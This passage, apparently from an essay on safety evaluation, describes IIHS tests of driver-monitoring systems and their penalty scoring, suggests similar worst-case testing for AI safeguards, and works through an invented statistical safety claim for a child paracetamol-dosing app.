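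- The tester hides their face under cheesecloth draped over a baseball cap. They can see the road, but the camera can't see them.
- The tester holds a foam block the size of a smartphone in both hands.
- The tester holds the block again with an ankle weight of up to five pounds strapped to the steering wheel, to imitate an owner who is trying to fool the sensor.

The car has to react within a set time, for example by alerting the driver within 15 seconds when both hands are holding the block. Testers run nearly every test three times, restarting the car between most runs, and only the worst result counts. If a car has separate hands-on and hands-free modes, each can get its own rating.

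The scoring stops good results in one area from hiding a serious gap in another. Each category adds penalty points, and a total above 49 means a poor rating. A poor result for safety features, which covers whether the automation works with the seat belt unfastened or emergency braking switched off, adds 50 points by itself. The category results that IIHS published give Ford's BlueCruise 73 penalty points, 50 of them for safety features, despite its good attention reminders.

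AI companies could run similar tests of age prediction or crisis banners and base the rating on the worst answer. Three runs would be too few, though, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. A safeguard that fails one time in ten would pass all three runs 73% of the time.

The IIHS tests are also limited to daylight, good weather, and flat, straight roads. They don't detect timers that reset at every glance, like the one in the San Antonio crash, and they can't show how owners will behave after a month of use. A maker needs to test whether the safeguard responds and then study users to learn whether that response prevents harm.

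### A worked safety claim

Suppose the maker redesigns its painkiller app for one narrow use, finding a child's dose of liquid paracetamol. The parent photographs the packet, and the app shows the printed maximum beside its own answer. The maker then runs a six-week study like the one above. All the results here are invented:

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults in the UK looking up a dose for a child aged 2 to 11, including adults with low literacy and those who are interrupted |
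| Claim | At most 20 uncaught overdoses per million answers |
| Hazard rate | 2 overdoses in 200,000 test conversations, written from real parents' messages |
| Observed catch rate | 65% overall (260 of 400 people), and 55% among those with low literacy (55 of 100) |
| Withdrawal event | The lower bound on the catch rate falls below 37% in either group |

Two overdoses in 200,000 conversations is a rate of 10 per million, but the 95% upper bound is about 31.5 per million. The lower bound on the overall catch rate is about 61%, which leaves at most 12 uncaught overdoses per million answers. For people with low literacy, the lower bound is 46%, which leaves at most 17. Each result combines two bounds that each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the maker can have at least 90% confidence in it.

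The claim depends on users catching some of the overdoses. If they caught none, the upper bound would be 31.5 per million, well above the limit. They have to catch at least 37%, and the withdrawal event is based on that figure. A reviewer could still object that the planted errors may be easier to spot than future ones, or that 200,000 test conversations may not include the strangest messages parents send. The claim also doesn't cover a 12-year-old looking after a younger brother. That is foreseeable misuse, so the maker would need a separate study or a way to prevent it.

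The maker would repeat the user study every six months, and sooner after a major update. If the lower bound fell below 37% in either group, the maker would withdraw the claim that day and the app would stop calculating doses. Parents would see only the dosing table from the packet until the maker had fixed the problem and tested the new version on a fresh group of people.
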